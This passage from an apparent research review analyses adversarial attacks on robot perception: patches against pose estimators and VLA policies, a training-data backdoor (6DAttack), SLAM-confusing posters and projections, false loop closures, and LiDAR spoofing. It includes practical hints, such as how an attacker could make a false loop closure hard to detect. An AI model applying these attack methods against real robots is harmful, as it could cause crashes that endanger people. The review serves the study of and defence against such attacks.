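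PVNet's internal output suggests that this is roughly what happened. For each pixel on the object, PVNet predicts the direction to each keypoint, and RANSAC picks the location on which most pixels agree. In the two examples Zhang and colleagues show, the attack moved this whole field of directions and deformed it only slightly. In GDR-Net, by contrast, the predicted outline of the object became ragged. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many votes RANSAC accepted, so the explanation is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement.

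U6DA, which shifts the substitute's attention in a chosen direction, was more effective than a standard gradient attack that disturbs the substitute's output. On one object, a bench vise, with UNet as the substitute, PVNet was correct in 19.7% of images under U6DA and 51.9% under the gradient attack. The choice of substitute also matters. PVNet was correct in 46.1% of images with UNet++, a close relative of UNet, and in 40.7% with four substitutes combined, so both were less effective for the attacker than UNet alone.

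The three colour networks differ in more than how they estimate the pose, so the table is only weak evidence that keypoints are safer than direct regression. Results also varied widely between objects. PVNet's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 0.2% on a power drill and from 98.5% to 41.5% on an iron. Zhang and colleagues also compared two versions of GDR-Net on scenes with partly hidden objects. The version trained on physically realistic renderings was more accurate without an attack (56.2% versus 47.4%) but less accurate with one (5.4% versus 9.6%).

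Depth data made a much larger difference, though the test favoured the networks that used it because U6DA changed the colours but not the depth measurements. A real-world attacker may be able to disturb both, since the stereo patches by Xing and colleagues also disturbed a commercial depth camera's depth maps. Even with correct depth, PVN3D's accuracy on the drill fell from 99.3% to 49.9%.

These are all digital changes to whole images. Some newer methods provide certified bounds on keypoint positions, which would be one way to limit such a shift.

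### A backdoor that moves keypoints in order

*6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poisons the training data so that the network shifts an object's keypoints together. The paper presents this as the first backdoor attack on 6D pose estimation. The attacker publishes a dataset in which some images contain an extra object, such as a cup, as a trigger, and gives the target object in those images a false pose. When the trigger later appears in view, a network trained on this dataset returns the target's pose shifted by an offset the attacker chose.

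Guo and colleagues found that the offset has to be regular. For PVNet, they moved the keypoints by a fixed displacement in a fixed order, because altering the object's outline would disrupt the geometry and make the attack fail. Networks that predict pose directly also needed a consistent change of pose, because irregular changes confused the training. So the regular errors that RANSAC cannot remove are also the easiest for a network to learn.

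In the best cases, the backdoored networks estimated every pose correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. The false pose matched the attacker's choice in up to 97.7% of images. The backdoor also worked on DenseFusion, the network that U6DA hardly affected, because the poisoned data included altered depth maps. Further training on clean images changed the direction of the offset but did not remove it. Guo and colleagues rendered the triggers into existing images and did not test the attack with physical objects, such as a real cup on a table.

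### A drone that misplaces a person

If a robot's task is to follow a person, an error in that person's estimated position can directly steer the robot. PULP-Frontnet, a small neural network for a palm-sized drone, uses a greyscale image of 160 × 96 pixels to estimate a person's 3D position relative to the drone and the direction the person faces. The drone then moves to keep the person in the middle of its view. If the network places the person 1 m too far to the left, the drone heads left.

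In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed attacking a drone by flying a second drone in front of it with a printed patch. For each false position that the attacker wants the target drone's network to output, they optimised both the patch and its placement in the image. The attacking drone can then move to select one of these false positions. In this first study, they pasted a single patch into recorded images and did not test the attack in flight.

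In a fuller version later the same year, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) mounted several patches on the attacking drone, which turns to show whichever one is needed. They optimised the patches on images from the network's public test set and 2,116 more from their own laboratory, and held back a tenth of all images for evaluation.

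The loss on those held-out images is the distance between the intended false position and the network's estimate. For the compressed version of the network that runs on the drone, a patch with optimised positions reduced the average loss to 0.046, or about 5 cm. A patch with random, fixed positions reached only 0.162. Three patches gave the attacker more control than one, but five added little more. False positions well above or below the drone were harder to produce, probably because few training images showed people there.

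The physical flights were much less precise. The attacker wanted the victim drone to follow a smooth curve that stayed within 0.5 m of a centre line. Hanfeld and colleagues measured the victim's average distance from the intended path in three set-ups.

| Who was in the flight space | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Victim drone and person | 0.57 m |
| Victim drone and attacking drone | 0.47 m |
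| Victim drone, attacking drone and person | 0.34 m |

The first set-up had no attack, so its error of 0.57 m is the baseline. With the attacking drone, the error was only 0.10 m lower, less than half the standard deviation within either test. A victim hovering on the centre line would never have been more than 0.5 m from the target. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the error of 0.34 m was lower because the person distracted the victim in the second half of that test and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. They attribute the large errors overall to drag on the patch, which kept the attacking drone slow.

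The flights show that a printed pattern can temporarily divert a drone's tracking from a visible person, which is enough to make it lose the person it is meant to follow. They do not support the claim that the attacker gains "full control" over the drone.

### Policies that output no pose

Many newer robots have no separate pose estimator. They use a visuomotor policy, a network that takes camera images and outputs the next movement of the arm or gripper. An attacker can still put a misleading object in front of the camera, but there is no estimated pose to compare with the true one, so researchers measure the attack's effect by counting failed tasks.

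In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a policy that uses a camera on a gripper to guide it to a tin of soup. A flat patch works poorly against such a camera because it appears to shrink and distort as the gripper moves to one side, so they optimised the colours on the whole surface of a nearby mustard bottle instead. The optimisation favoured textures that turned the gripper towards the bottle and moved it closer. It began with distant views, in which only coarse shapes are visible, and added fine detail later.

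In 500 simulated episodes per setting, the full method made the gripper miss its target 82% of the time on average and sent it to the bottle 80% of the time. Without the attack, the policy could succeed from every starting position used. In a separate comparison across viewing angles, the bottle attracted the gripper in 58% of episodes and a flat patch did so in 40%. Beyond 70 degrees, the figures were 34% and 11%.

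The attack succeeds largely because it draws the gripper closer to the bottle. When Lee and colleagues optimised a texture only to make the movements as wrong as possible, the gripper missed its target in just 15% of episodes, because the bottle soon left the camera's view and the policy recovered. With the full method, the bottle stayed in view after each wrong movement and could cause the next one. A test on single images would not have shown this difference.

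The texture also worked on policies with other image networks, sending the gripper to the bottle in 57% to 71% of episodes. Lee and colleagues then printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a Fetch robot in two scenes, with 30 trials for each object and scene. In each set of 30 trials, the robot missed its target 18 to 23 times and went to the adversarial object 15 to 22 times, for a total of 82 misses and 71 diversions in 120 trials. This is stronger physical evidence than the drone flights, though Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for the same objects with plain surfaces. A reach counted as successful if the gripper came within 10 cm, and the robot did not have to grasp anything.

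### One patch beneath many objects

Vision-language-action models are larger policies that take a written instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", along with the images. World action models are related policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one patch on both kinds in *One Patch, Many Policies*. The patch is a coloured 25 cm square that lies flat beneath an object the robot has to handle and stays in place when the object moves.

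The patch was optimised on one world action model, FastWAM, to change the model's internal state just before it outputs a movement. The optimisation does not target any particular wrong movement. One version of the patch was optimised using "RMS", which measures the size and direction of the change, and the other using "cosine", which measures only the direction.

Liu and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks. They ran each task ten times, giving 400 trials for each policy and condition. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

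| Policy | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch, used as a control, accounts for more than half of the drop for FastWAM, so an unfamiliar square under the object causes much of the harm whatever its pattern. For the other four policies, which were not used in the optimisation, most of the drop comes from the optimised pattern.

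The effect of the RMS patch on FastWAM also varied by suite. The patch cut success to 9% on the suite used for optimisation and to 10% on the suite that varies the objects, but the policy still completed 58% of tasks on the suite that varies the layout and 64% on the suite that varies the goal.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the RMS patch to three fixed places on the table, the policies completed between 50% and 91% of tasks, compared with 24% to 49% when it lay beneath the object. In six tasks with two movable objects, they put the RMS patch beneath the second object, and the five policies together succeeded in only 10 of 300 trials. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore move the patch to choose which object the robot will fail to handle. All six tasks came from the suite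 used for optimisation, and this test had no random patch for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the failures the pattern caused.

Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the paper itself gives no success rates or trial counts for those tests.

### Is the policy wrong about geometry?

A policy that receives only an image and reliably moves a gripper to a tin from many starting positions must encode where the tin is relative to the gripper. An attack that corrupts this encoded position is an attack on geometric perception, even though no module outputs a pose.

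Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, argue that a vision-language-action model first finds its own arm in the image, then finds the object, and then plans the movement from one to the other. A patch that passes for the arm would give the plan a false starting point. They observe that patches which earlier attackers optimised only to cause wrong movements came to resemble robot arm joints, and that a plain picture of an arm transferred better between models than several optimised patches did. Their own attack suppresses the model's internal features for the real arm and makes its features for the patch resemble those for an arm. The attack caused an average failure rate of 63.7% across 12 models that it had not been optimised on.

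Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, instead interpret a patch's resemblance to the gripper as a sign that it has adapted too closely to one robot and one scene, which should make it transfer worse. Their patch shows no arm. It moves the model's image features away from their normal values, attracts the attention that links words to image regions, and weakens the match between image and instruction. In simulation, it reduced the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.3% to 5.8%, while the earlier patches left it between 41% and 69%.

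An attack can therefore be effective without imitating an arm, but this does not establish that confusion between words and images causes the failure. In a harder transfer test, the robot completed 61.5% of tasks with the full patch, 62.5% without the attention term and 63.5% without the instruction term. Without the term that disturbs the image features, it completed 85.8%. Most of the effect thus came from disturbing those features, which could encode position, identity or both. Lu and colleagues call this test "physical" because they made the patch on a model trained with real-world data, but the robot was simulated.

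In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the gripper usually reached the adversarial object, so the policy had located that object well enough. The policy seems to have chosen the wrong object rather than misjudged its position. The result from Liu and colleagues is harder to classify. A patch beneath an object could shift the object's encoded position, make the object unrecognisable, or disrupt control of the gripper once the patch fills the wrist camera's view. Any of these would impair the handling of that object without affecting the other one.

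A failed task does not show that an attack corrupted the robot's pose estimate, since a grasp can fail even when the estimate is correct. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) deforms an object to make it harder to hold, by increasing the torque that gravity exerts on the grasp and reducing the grasp's stability. A better test would be to train a small read-out network to recover the object's position from the policy's internal layers, as Bratulić and colleagues did for camera geometry in VGGT. If the attack shifted the recovered position 5 cm to the left and the gripper also went 5 cm to the left, the error would be geometric. If the recovered position stayed correct but the gripper went to the wrong place, the fault would lie in recognising the object, linking it to the instruction or choosing the movement.

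If a robot estimates an object's pose, the manufacturer can have it compare that pose with a depth measurement before the arm moves. A policy that outputs only movements provides no pose to compare. The robot could still check where its arm appears in the image against its joint readings, which would help against a patch that imitates the arm, but not if the policy locates a bottle correctly and mistakes it for the target.

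## Attacks on visual odometry and visual SLAM

If a robot arm misjudges where a tin stands, it can take another picture and try again. A robot that misjudges its own movement gets no such fresh start, because visual odometry calculates each position from the one before. Write the motion between two successive frames as a rotation $R_t$ and a translation $q_t$. The position after L frames is then

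$$p_L = q_1 + R_1 q_2 + R_1R_2\,q_3 + \dots + R_1R_2\cdots R_{L-1}\,q_L .$$

A mistake in one translation shifts every later position by the same amount, but a mistake in $R_1$ rotates every later translation, so the position error grows as the robot moves.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an attack adds 0.1 degree to the estimated heading in every metre. After s metres the heading error is ks, where k is 0.00175 radians per metre, and the sideways error is approximately

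$$\int_0^s k\,r\,dr = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,s^2 .$$

That is 9 cm after 10 m, 2.2 m after 50 m and 8.7 m after 100 m.

An attack that lasts for only part of the journey can cause an error that keeps growing after the attack ends. If the robot sees an adversarial patch only during the first 20 m, the sideways error is just 35 cm when the patch disappears from view. But the heading is still wrong by 2 degrees, so the sideways error reaches 3.1 m by the 100 m mark. A later loop closure can correct this drift, but plain odometry has no loop closure.

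### A patch optimised over whole flights

Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, optimised a patch for its accumulated effect. Their target was TartanVO, a neural network that estimates a camera's motion from pairs of images. The patch P maximises the distance between the end point implied by the network's estimates and the true end point:

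$$\max_{P}\; \Bigl\lVert\, q\Bigl(\prod_{t}\hat\delta_t(P)\Bigr) - q\Bigl(\prod_{t}\delta_t\Bigr) \Bigr\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the true motion as a single matrix combining rotation and translation, $\hat\delta_t(P)$ is the network's estimate of that motion when the patch is in view, and $q$ extracts the position from the product.

In practice they also added up this error over shorter stretches of each flight. One version used only stretches that begin at the first frame, and the other averaged over stretches that begin anywhere. The first did best on the flights used for optimisation, and the second on new flights. This is plausible, because a patch that works from any starting frame depends less on one particular approach.

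A single camera cannot measure how far it has moved, so Nemcovsky and colleagues supplied the true length of each motion, which they argue a real vehicle could estimate from its speed. The patch could therefore make the network misjudge the direction of travel and the rotation, but not the distance covered. On a straight flight with correct step lengths, a constant direction error of 36 degrees puts the end point off by about 61% of the distance travelled.

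Most of the tests used a rendered city, with the patch on the side of a building. The patch was 30 m square, about as tall as a ten-storey block, and filled 22% of the image on average. The table gives the position error at the end of the flight as a share of the distance travelled. The values without a patch were calculated from the ratios that Nemcovsky and colleagues report.

| Test | Distance | Without the patch | With the patch |
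|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patch for each flight | 10 m | about 26% | 103% |
| One patch for all flights, same flights | 10 m | about 26% | 80% |
| One patch, new starting positions | 10 m | about 26% | 61% |
| Closed loop | 45 m | about 63% | 71% |
| Recordings from a real drone, new starting positions | 1.56 m | about 15% | 19% |

Patches with random colours slightly reduced the error, as did shuffled versions of the adversarial patch. The adversarial patch's effect therefore came from the arrangement of its pattern, not just from the presence of a colourful board. The new flights took place in front of the same building with the patch in the same position, so they show that it works from other viewpoints but not that it would work in another street.

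The error depended heavily on the size of the patch. A patch that filled 10% of the image raised the error after 10 m to 48%, while one that filled 7.5% raised it to only 31%, about half a metre more than without a patch.

In the closed-loop test, a simulated drone steered towards a target using TartanVO's position estimates. With the patch, the error after 45 m was 71%, or about 32 m, which is only 1.12 times the error of about 28.5 m without it. The test mainly shows that TartanVO could not navigate this scene even without an attack. The open-loop results are better evidence of the patch's effect because the error without the patch was smaller.

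For the last row of the table, Nemcovsky and colleagues flew a small drone indoors and calculated how the patch would appear in the recorded images, where it filled about 9% of the view. The difference between 15% and 19% of 1.56 m is less than 7 cm. A patch tailored to a single flight caused a larger error of 34%, or about half a metre.

### Features that look alike

This kind of optimisation requires a gradient from the estimated path back to the pixels of the patch, which classical systems such as ORB-SLAM3 do not provide. They detect corners (points that are much brighter or darker than their surroundings), describe the neighbourhood of each corner in a short code, and match corners between successive frames when their codes agree. RANSAC then discards matches that do not fit the common motion.

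Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, found that arbitrary disturbances do little to disrupt feature matching. When they changed randomly chosen pixels in driving images, ORB-SLAM2 rarely selected those pixels as features, and its map stayed the same. They then put a pattern of many near-identical dots beside a road. ORB-SLAM2 selected the dots as features but matched them wrongly between frames because it could not tell them apart. It still matched the features outside the pattern correctly.

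The ambiguity is the same as with the tiled wall, except that the two images come from different moments instead of different cameras. Suppose the dots are 10 pixels apart and the car's motion moves each of them 9 pixels to the right. The closest dot to each old position is now an identical one 1 pixel to the left. If the software picks that one, it calculates that the car has hardly moved. This could explain two of the errors Chen and colleagues observed. In a corridor, ORB-SLAM3 estimated that a moving robot was stationary, and on a recording of a country road, ORB-SLAM2 estimated that the car had stopped after 35 m.

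The full attack hides such a pattern in an ordinary-looking advertising poster and adapts it to the place where it will hang. Posters without this adaptation had only a slight effect. The attacker needs to know which SLAM system the victim uses and must photograph the place beforehand with similar equipment, but does not need access to the victim's images.

Chen and colleagues tested five SLAM systems with a car on stretches of 20 to 80 m, with a small wheeled robot on indoor routes of 5 to 20 m, and on public driving recordings into which they pasted the patches. The table shows some of the errors, each a root mean square over the route.

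| Setting | System | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, corridor | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.52 m | 7.02 m |
| Robot, shopping mall | ORB-SLAM3 | 2.19 m | 4.77 m |
| Car, city centre | ORB-SLAM3 | 9.92 m | 14.22 m |
| Car, rural road | ORB-SLAM3 | 13.92 m | 25.40 m |
| Car, warehouse | ORB-SLAM2 | 14.95 m | lost track |
| KITTI recording | DynaSLAM | 3.25 m | 23.20 m |
| RobotCar recording | ORB-SLAM2 | 12.77 m | lost track |

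The highest error reported in the abstract, 713%, matches the KITTI row, where 23.20 m is about 7.1 times 3.25 m. That percentage is the ratio of the two errors, and the increase is about 614%. The result comes from a recording with a patch pasted in, not from driving a car past a real patch.

The results with the real car are harder to interpret because the systems performed badly even without an attack. Without patches, errors ranged from 7.2 to 16.8 m across the five systems and five locations. Chen and colleagues point out that errors above 13 m are dangerous on lanes less than 4 m wide, but a car that relied on these systems alone would leave its lane even without an attack. The corridor result is more convincing, since an error of 1.52 m leaves the estimated position within the building, while one of 7.02 m puts it far outside a corridor less than 3 m wide.

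The patches also had less effect when more objects were moving. With fewer than five moving objects in view, they raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 3.26 to 16.06 m. With more than ten, the error was already 13.20 m without the patches and rose only to 14.05 m. Results may also vary considerably between repeated tests, as the paper gives ORB-SLAM3's error under attack in a library as 5.81 m in one table and 10.31 m in another.

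In one experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked a robot that was steering using its visual SLAM estimate. They put a patch about 30 cm square on a rubbish bin in a corridor 2 m wide and told the robot to drive to a point 8.5 m away. The robot drove straight there without the patch, but with it, the robot's map showed a false bend in the corridor and the robot turned into the wall. This is the clearest physical evidence that a printed pattern can cause a collision through visual SLAM. It would be stronger with a count of repeated runs and a comparison with an ordinary poster on the same bin.

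### A detector for unusual textures

The repetition that confuses the matching can also help a defender detect the attack. Chen and colleagues' detector first converts each image into a texture map that records how strongly each pixel differs from its neighbours. In this map, the hidden pattern looks denser than the objects around it. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal examples, then tries to reconstruct the texture, and a poor reconstruction indicates that the texture is unusual.

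In a test on 100 driving scenes, which included ordinary billboards and pedestrians, the detector caught 36 of the 38 attacks and raised no false alarm in the 62 scenes without an attack. With only 62 such scenes, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level. A delivery robot that passes hundreds of billboards a day would need a much lower rate, so the detector needs a larger test before anyone connects it to the brakes.

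When the detector raises an alarm, the SLAM system gives less weight to suspicious features. It replaces the squared error E of each feature with

$$\Bigl(\frac{r}{\mu}\Bigr)^{2} \log\Bigl(1 + \Bigl(\frac{\mu}{r}\Bigr)^{2} E\Bigr),$$

where r is the feature's reliability and μ is a constant. For a large error of E = 100, a feature with r = μ contributes 4.6 to the total, and a feature with a tenth of that reliability contributes only 0.09. The aim is to trust features in sparsely textured areas more than those in dense ones. The paper states that r rises with the density of the surrounding features, which would have the opposite effect, so this is probably a slip in the text.

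With this defence, none of the systems lost track in the real-world tests, but their accuracy did not return to normal in every test. ORB-SLAM3's error in the corridor fell from 7.64 to 4.77 m, still about three times the error without an attack. On the KITTI recording, DynaSLAM's error fell from 23.20 to 3.07 m, about the same as without a patch.

All 38 attacks used the method that the detector was designed to catch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make patches that imitate normal textures more closely, but they did not test such an adaptive attack. Imitating normal textures would constrain the attacker, because a pattern without repeated features should also cause fewer false matches. An adaptive test would have to measure how effective the attack remains.

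### A moving picture in front of a still camera

Image motion alone does not show whether the scene or the camera is moving. If a pattern at depth Z shifts Δu pixels to the left, the image changes as if the camera had moved ZΔu/f to the right, where f is the focal length in pixels. SLAM systems usually rely on the assumption that most of the visible scene is stationary, which an attacker can break with a projector.

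Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) call this the Phantom Path Attack in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*. They pointed a stationary camera at a screen, showed it a high-contrast pattern that drifted steadily in one direction, and ran ORB-SLAM3 on the images. Unlike the posters, the pattern should not repeat, because the attacker wants the software to match every feature correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the camera's motion. A checkerboard did not work because ORB-SLAM3 usually found too few corners on it to start.

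The estimated position of the stationary camera moved by up to 252 m in 30 seconds. The next table gives the shift for one of the patterns, a random black-and-white texture. The figures for the real camera come from the tests at noon.

| Distance to the screen | Share of the simulated view | Shift in simulation | Shift with a real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | all | 124.7 m | 231.1 m |
| 0.9 m | 81% | 114.9 m | 204.1 m |
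| 1.0 m | 66% | 96.8 m | 199.8 m |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81.0 m | 176.9 m |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 12.7 m, then lost track | 162.2 m |
| 1.3 m | 39% | 18.3 m, then lost track | 152.3 m |

In simulation, the effect of this pattern collapsed once the screen filled less than about half of the view, as expected of a method that follows the majority of its matches. A smaller screen can still supply most of the matches, because a textured screen in front of a plain wall can contain most of the corners. A second pattern still produced a shift of 92.6 m when the screen filled 46% of the view, and its effect fell sharply only at 39%.

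No collapse occurred with the real camera at any distance tested. Ebine and colleagues attribute this to the real camera capturing more of the screen than the simulated one. A designer therefore can't take 50% as a safe limit. It is also unclear from the paper's text whether ORB-SLAM3 used the camera's depth measurements. If it worked from single images, its scale was arbitrary, and the shifts are better compared with one another than read as distances in metres.

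Ebine and colleagues also used the false position estimates to control a simulated drone. The drone started on the floor of a warehouse, 60 m from a large screen, and was supposed to fly towards it at a height of 3 m. The pattern on the screen moved downwards, so ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the drone was rising, and the controller made it descend. With a screen 12 m wide and 9 m high, the drone ended up about 70 m below its starting point (the paper's conclusion gives about 60 m). Smaller screens caused smaller deviations. The simulation must have let the drone pass through the ground, since it started on the floor. A real drone would have crashed after falling about 3 m, so the 70 m figure is a poor measure of the attack's severity.

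The simulated drone had no inertial sensor and used a simplified model of flight. Many real drones have an inertial unit, which would measure no acceleration to match the rapid climb estimated from the camera images. Ebine and colleagues recommend adding such sensors but did not test whether they stop the attack. They also suggest removing moving objects from the images, but this may fail when the projection fills most of the view, because the software must then identify which part of the image is moving.

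The moving pattern might also work on a smaller surface if the attacker positions it well. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori placed patches with moving content at vulnerable points in a simulated scene. They report serious deviations in feature-based visual odometry, but their short abstract gives no figures.

### Noise against learned feature detectors

Some newer SLAM systems find features with a neural network and use a classical back end for the rest. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* tests one such system, GCN-SLAM, on indoor recordings from the TUM dataset. The attacker can alter the input images but knows nothing about the system's feature detector, and generates the noise by attacking an unrelated image classification network.

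GCN-SLAM tracked every frame in a recording of a whole room, but noise of up to 5% of the brightness range per pixel (about 13 of 255 levels) left it without a pose for 76% of the frames. In a recording of a desk with many distinct objects, it never lost track, even with noise of up to 30%, though its average error rose from 2 to 14 cm. The noise differs in every frame, so the detected features scatter to new positions each time and are harder to match.

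In the recording with 76% untracked frames, the average trajectory error rose only from 21 to 30 cm. The calculation assigns each untracked frame the last known pose, so the average error can stay low even when the system has no current pose estimate for most of the recording.

The attack doesn't have to affect every frame. In one recording, noise in 39% of the frames caused an average error of 61 cm, almost as much as noise in all of them (63 cm). The noisy frames were those that followed unusually long processing times, a sign that the system was already having difficulty. Much of the error appeared only after these frames had passed, as expected, since odometry accumulates errors.

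The same noise disrupted DXSLAM, which has a different learned detector. On the room recording in which GCN-SLAM lost 76% of the frames, DXSLAM's share of untracked frames rose from 9% to 96%. On some other recordings DXSLAM was already unreliable without noise, and in one of them moderate noise reduced the share from 52% to 16%. When the noise affected the depth images, GCN-SLAM could not estimate any poses.

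The study does not compare these effects with those of random noise of the same strength, so some of the damage may come from poor image quality rather than the adversarial pattern. Its strongest noise, at 30% of the brightness range, would probably disturb many feature detectors whatever its pattern.

### False loop closures

Loop closure is a worthwhile target because it is meant to correct accumulated errors. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that designers usually make loop closure cautious, accepting that it will miss some real returns to a place in order to avoid false ones. This caution protects against places that look alike by chance, but an attacker can try to make two places look similar enough to be matched.

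Xu and colleagues caused a false loop closure in ORB-SLAM2 on a KITTI recording. They made two distinct places, a T-junction and a straight stretch of road, look more alike by copying objects from one scene to the other and adding small, richly textured patches to both. They kept the relative size and position of the added items the same in both images because ORB-SLAM2 compares the arrangement of features as well as their appearance. This produced 34 matched pairs of keypoints, enough for the software to accept a loop closure. When the vehicle reached the junction, the system moved its estimated position to the straight road.

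This was a single simulated example, and Xu and colleagues call for physical tests. A real attacker would have to alter two places, and the vehicle would have to pass both from suitable angles. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite Ikram and colleagues, who also produced false loop closures by placing simple textured patches at chosen locations. *Attacking the Loop* (Kim, Urschler and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks on loop-closure detectors that represent places as graphs. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* studies attacks on place recognition and detectors for those attacks.

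How far a false closure distorts the map depends on how the back end shares out the contradiction. Take a robot that travels in a straight line in N steps. Let σ be the typical error of each step and τ the assumed error of the loop closure. If the closure disagrees with the odometry by a distance D, a least-squares back end changes each step by

$$\frac{D\,\sigma^2}{N\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Suppose σ and τ are both 5 cm and the robot has driven 100 m in steps of 1 m. If a false closure then places it back at the start, each step shrinks by 99 cm and the estimated path shrinks to about 1 m. Each correction is about 20 times the usual error, which is easy to recognise, and a back end that caps the penalty for large residuals can reject the closure.

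A false loop closure is harder to detect when it shifts the robot's estimated position only a short distance. Suppose a warehouse robot has driven 400 steps, with a typical odometry error of 5 cm per step, and a false closure places it at the next shelf bay, 2 m from its true position. Spread over all the steps, the correction changes each by only 5 mm, a tenth of its usual error. Random errors would by then have caused a typical drift of 5 cm × √400 = 1 m, so a correction of 2 m is not especially suspicious. The longer a robot has travelled since its last genuine closure, the more it needs a new one and the less reliably it can check that closure against its odometry. An attacker who wants to mislead the robot without causing an obvious jump would therefore do best to imitate a nearby place after the robot has travelled a long way without a genuine closure.

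### Lost or misled

These attacks cause different kinds of failure, and the average error doesn't reliably show which is worse. Chen and colleagues tested 75 combinations of system and location with the car, the robot and the public recordings. The patches made the system lose track in 13 and increased the error in the other 62. A wheeled robot that loses track can stop and wait for help, but a drone that relies on its camera to hover has no equally safe response.

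A repeated pattern can also cause large errors while the system keeps tracking, but the attacker has little control over them because the false matches depend on the robot's speed, the distance to the poster and whatever else is in view. The attacker doesn't need much control in a corridor 2 m wide, where almost any wrong turn leads to a wall, but on an open factory floor the same error might only delay the robot.

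The moving projection lets the attacker choose the direction in which the estimate moves. Ebine and colleagues write that any direction is possible, but their drone test covers only upward movement, and the attacker did not choose the distance. A false loop closure can let the attacker choose where the estimate ends up, because the attacker decides which place the robot mistakes for its current location. This attack requires the most preparation and so far has the weakest evidence.

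## Attacks on LiDAR localisation and sensor fusion

A printed pattern that confuses a camera has little effect on a LiDAR, because a LiDAR measures the distance to the paper, not what is printed on it. To mislead a LiDAR from outside, an attacker has to change the echoes that reach it.

### How a false echo adds or hides points

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, but a plain laser pulse carries nothing that identifies its source. A pulse from an attacker's laser that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the sensor fires therefore produces a point 30 m away, even if the space there is empty. Each extra nanosecond moves the point 15 cm farther away. With many such pulses, an attacker can make a wall appear in the point cloud.

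The same interference can hide real objects. If the false pulse is stronger than the true echo, the sensor records the false distance instead of the real point. Flooding the sensor with badly timed pulses turns part of the scan into scattered noise, and filtering out that noise may leave a gap. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) explains that a LiDAR system treats a missing return as the absence of an object, so the gap looks like open space.

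Injection attacks add false points to a LiDAR scan, and removal attacks delete real ones. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments that falsified about 7,000 points, 99% of those in an 83-degree sector, or removed almost all points within 80 degrees. Both sectors are less than a quarter of a full circle, and a rotating LiDAR still measures true distances in every other direction. Whether the robot can localise itself from those measurements depends on what objects stand in those directions.

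### Ten points in a corridor

Scan matching hardly constrains a robot's position along a blank corridor, because a point on a flat surface gives information only in the direction perpendicular to that surface. If $n_i$ is this direction for point i, and the robot's heading is already known, the information in the whole scan is

$$H = \sum_i n_i n_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose 1,000 points lie on the side walls and 10 lie on door frames that jut out and face along the corridor. With x along the corridor and y across it,

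$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1000 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each distance has a random error of 2 cm, the position is accurate to 2/√1000 cm, or 0.6 mm, across the corridor and to 2/√10 cm, or 6 mm, along it. The second figure depends on only the 10 points on the door frames, 1% of the total. If an attacker hides the door frames, the scan no longer determines the position along the corridor. If the attacker instead adds 40 false points, on surfaces that seem to have shifted by 1 m, and the matching software accepts them, the least-squares estimate moves by 40/50 of a metre, or 80 cm.

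Nagata and colleagues turned this reasoning into a vulnerability score, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the scan constrains the pose least. Mathematically, this is the eigenvector $v_{\min}$ that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue of H. In the corridor it points along the corridor.
2. For each point, find the direction $u_i$ that it constrains most, and calculate its importance as $I_i = |v_{\min}\cdot u_i|$. A point on a door frame scores 1 and a point on a side wall scores 0.
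3. Add up the importance of the points in each 5-degree sector around the robot. Sectors close to the most important one count in favour of the attacker. Sectors too far round for a single spoofing device to reach count against, and more so the farther away they are.

The score is high when the few points that constrain the robot's position estimate lie close together, as in an open area with one building. It is low in a courtyard, where the surrounding walls constrain the estimate in every direction. The full calculation also covers rotation.

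### What SLAMSpoof did to three algorithms

Nagata and colleagues tested the score in simulation and then attacked a LiDAR-equipped ground vehicle. Of the three localisation algorithms, KISS-ICP and A-LOAM match each scan to recent scans, while hdl_localization matches it to a stored map. The table gives the position errors in metres.

| Algorithm | Simulated injection, lowest scores | Simulated injection, highest scores | Real injection | Real removal |
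|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.6 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| A-LOAM | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| hdl_localization | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

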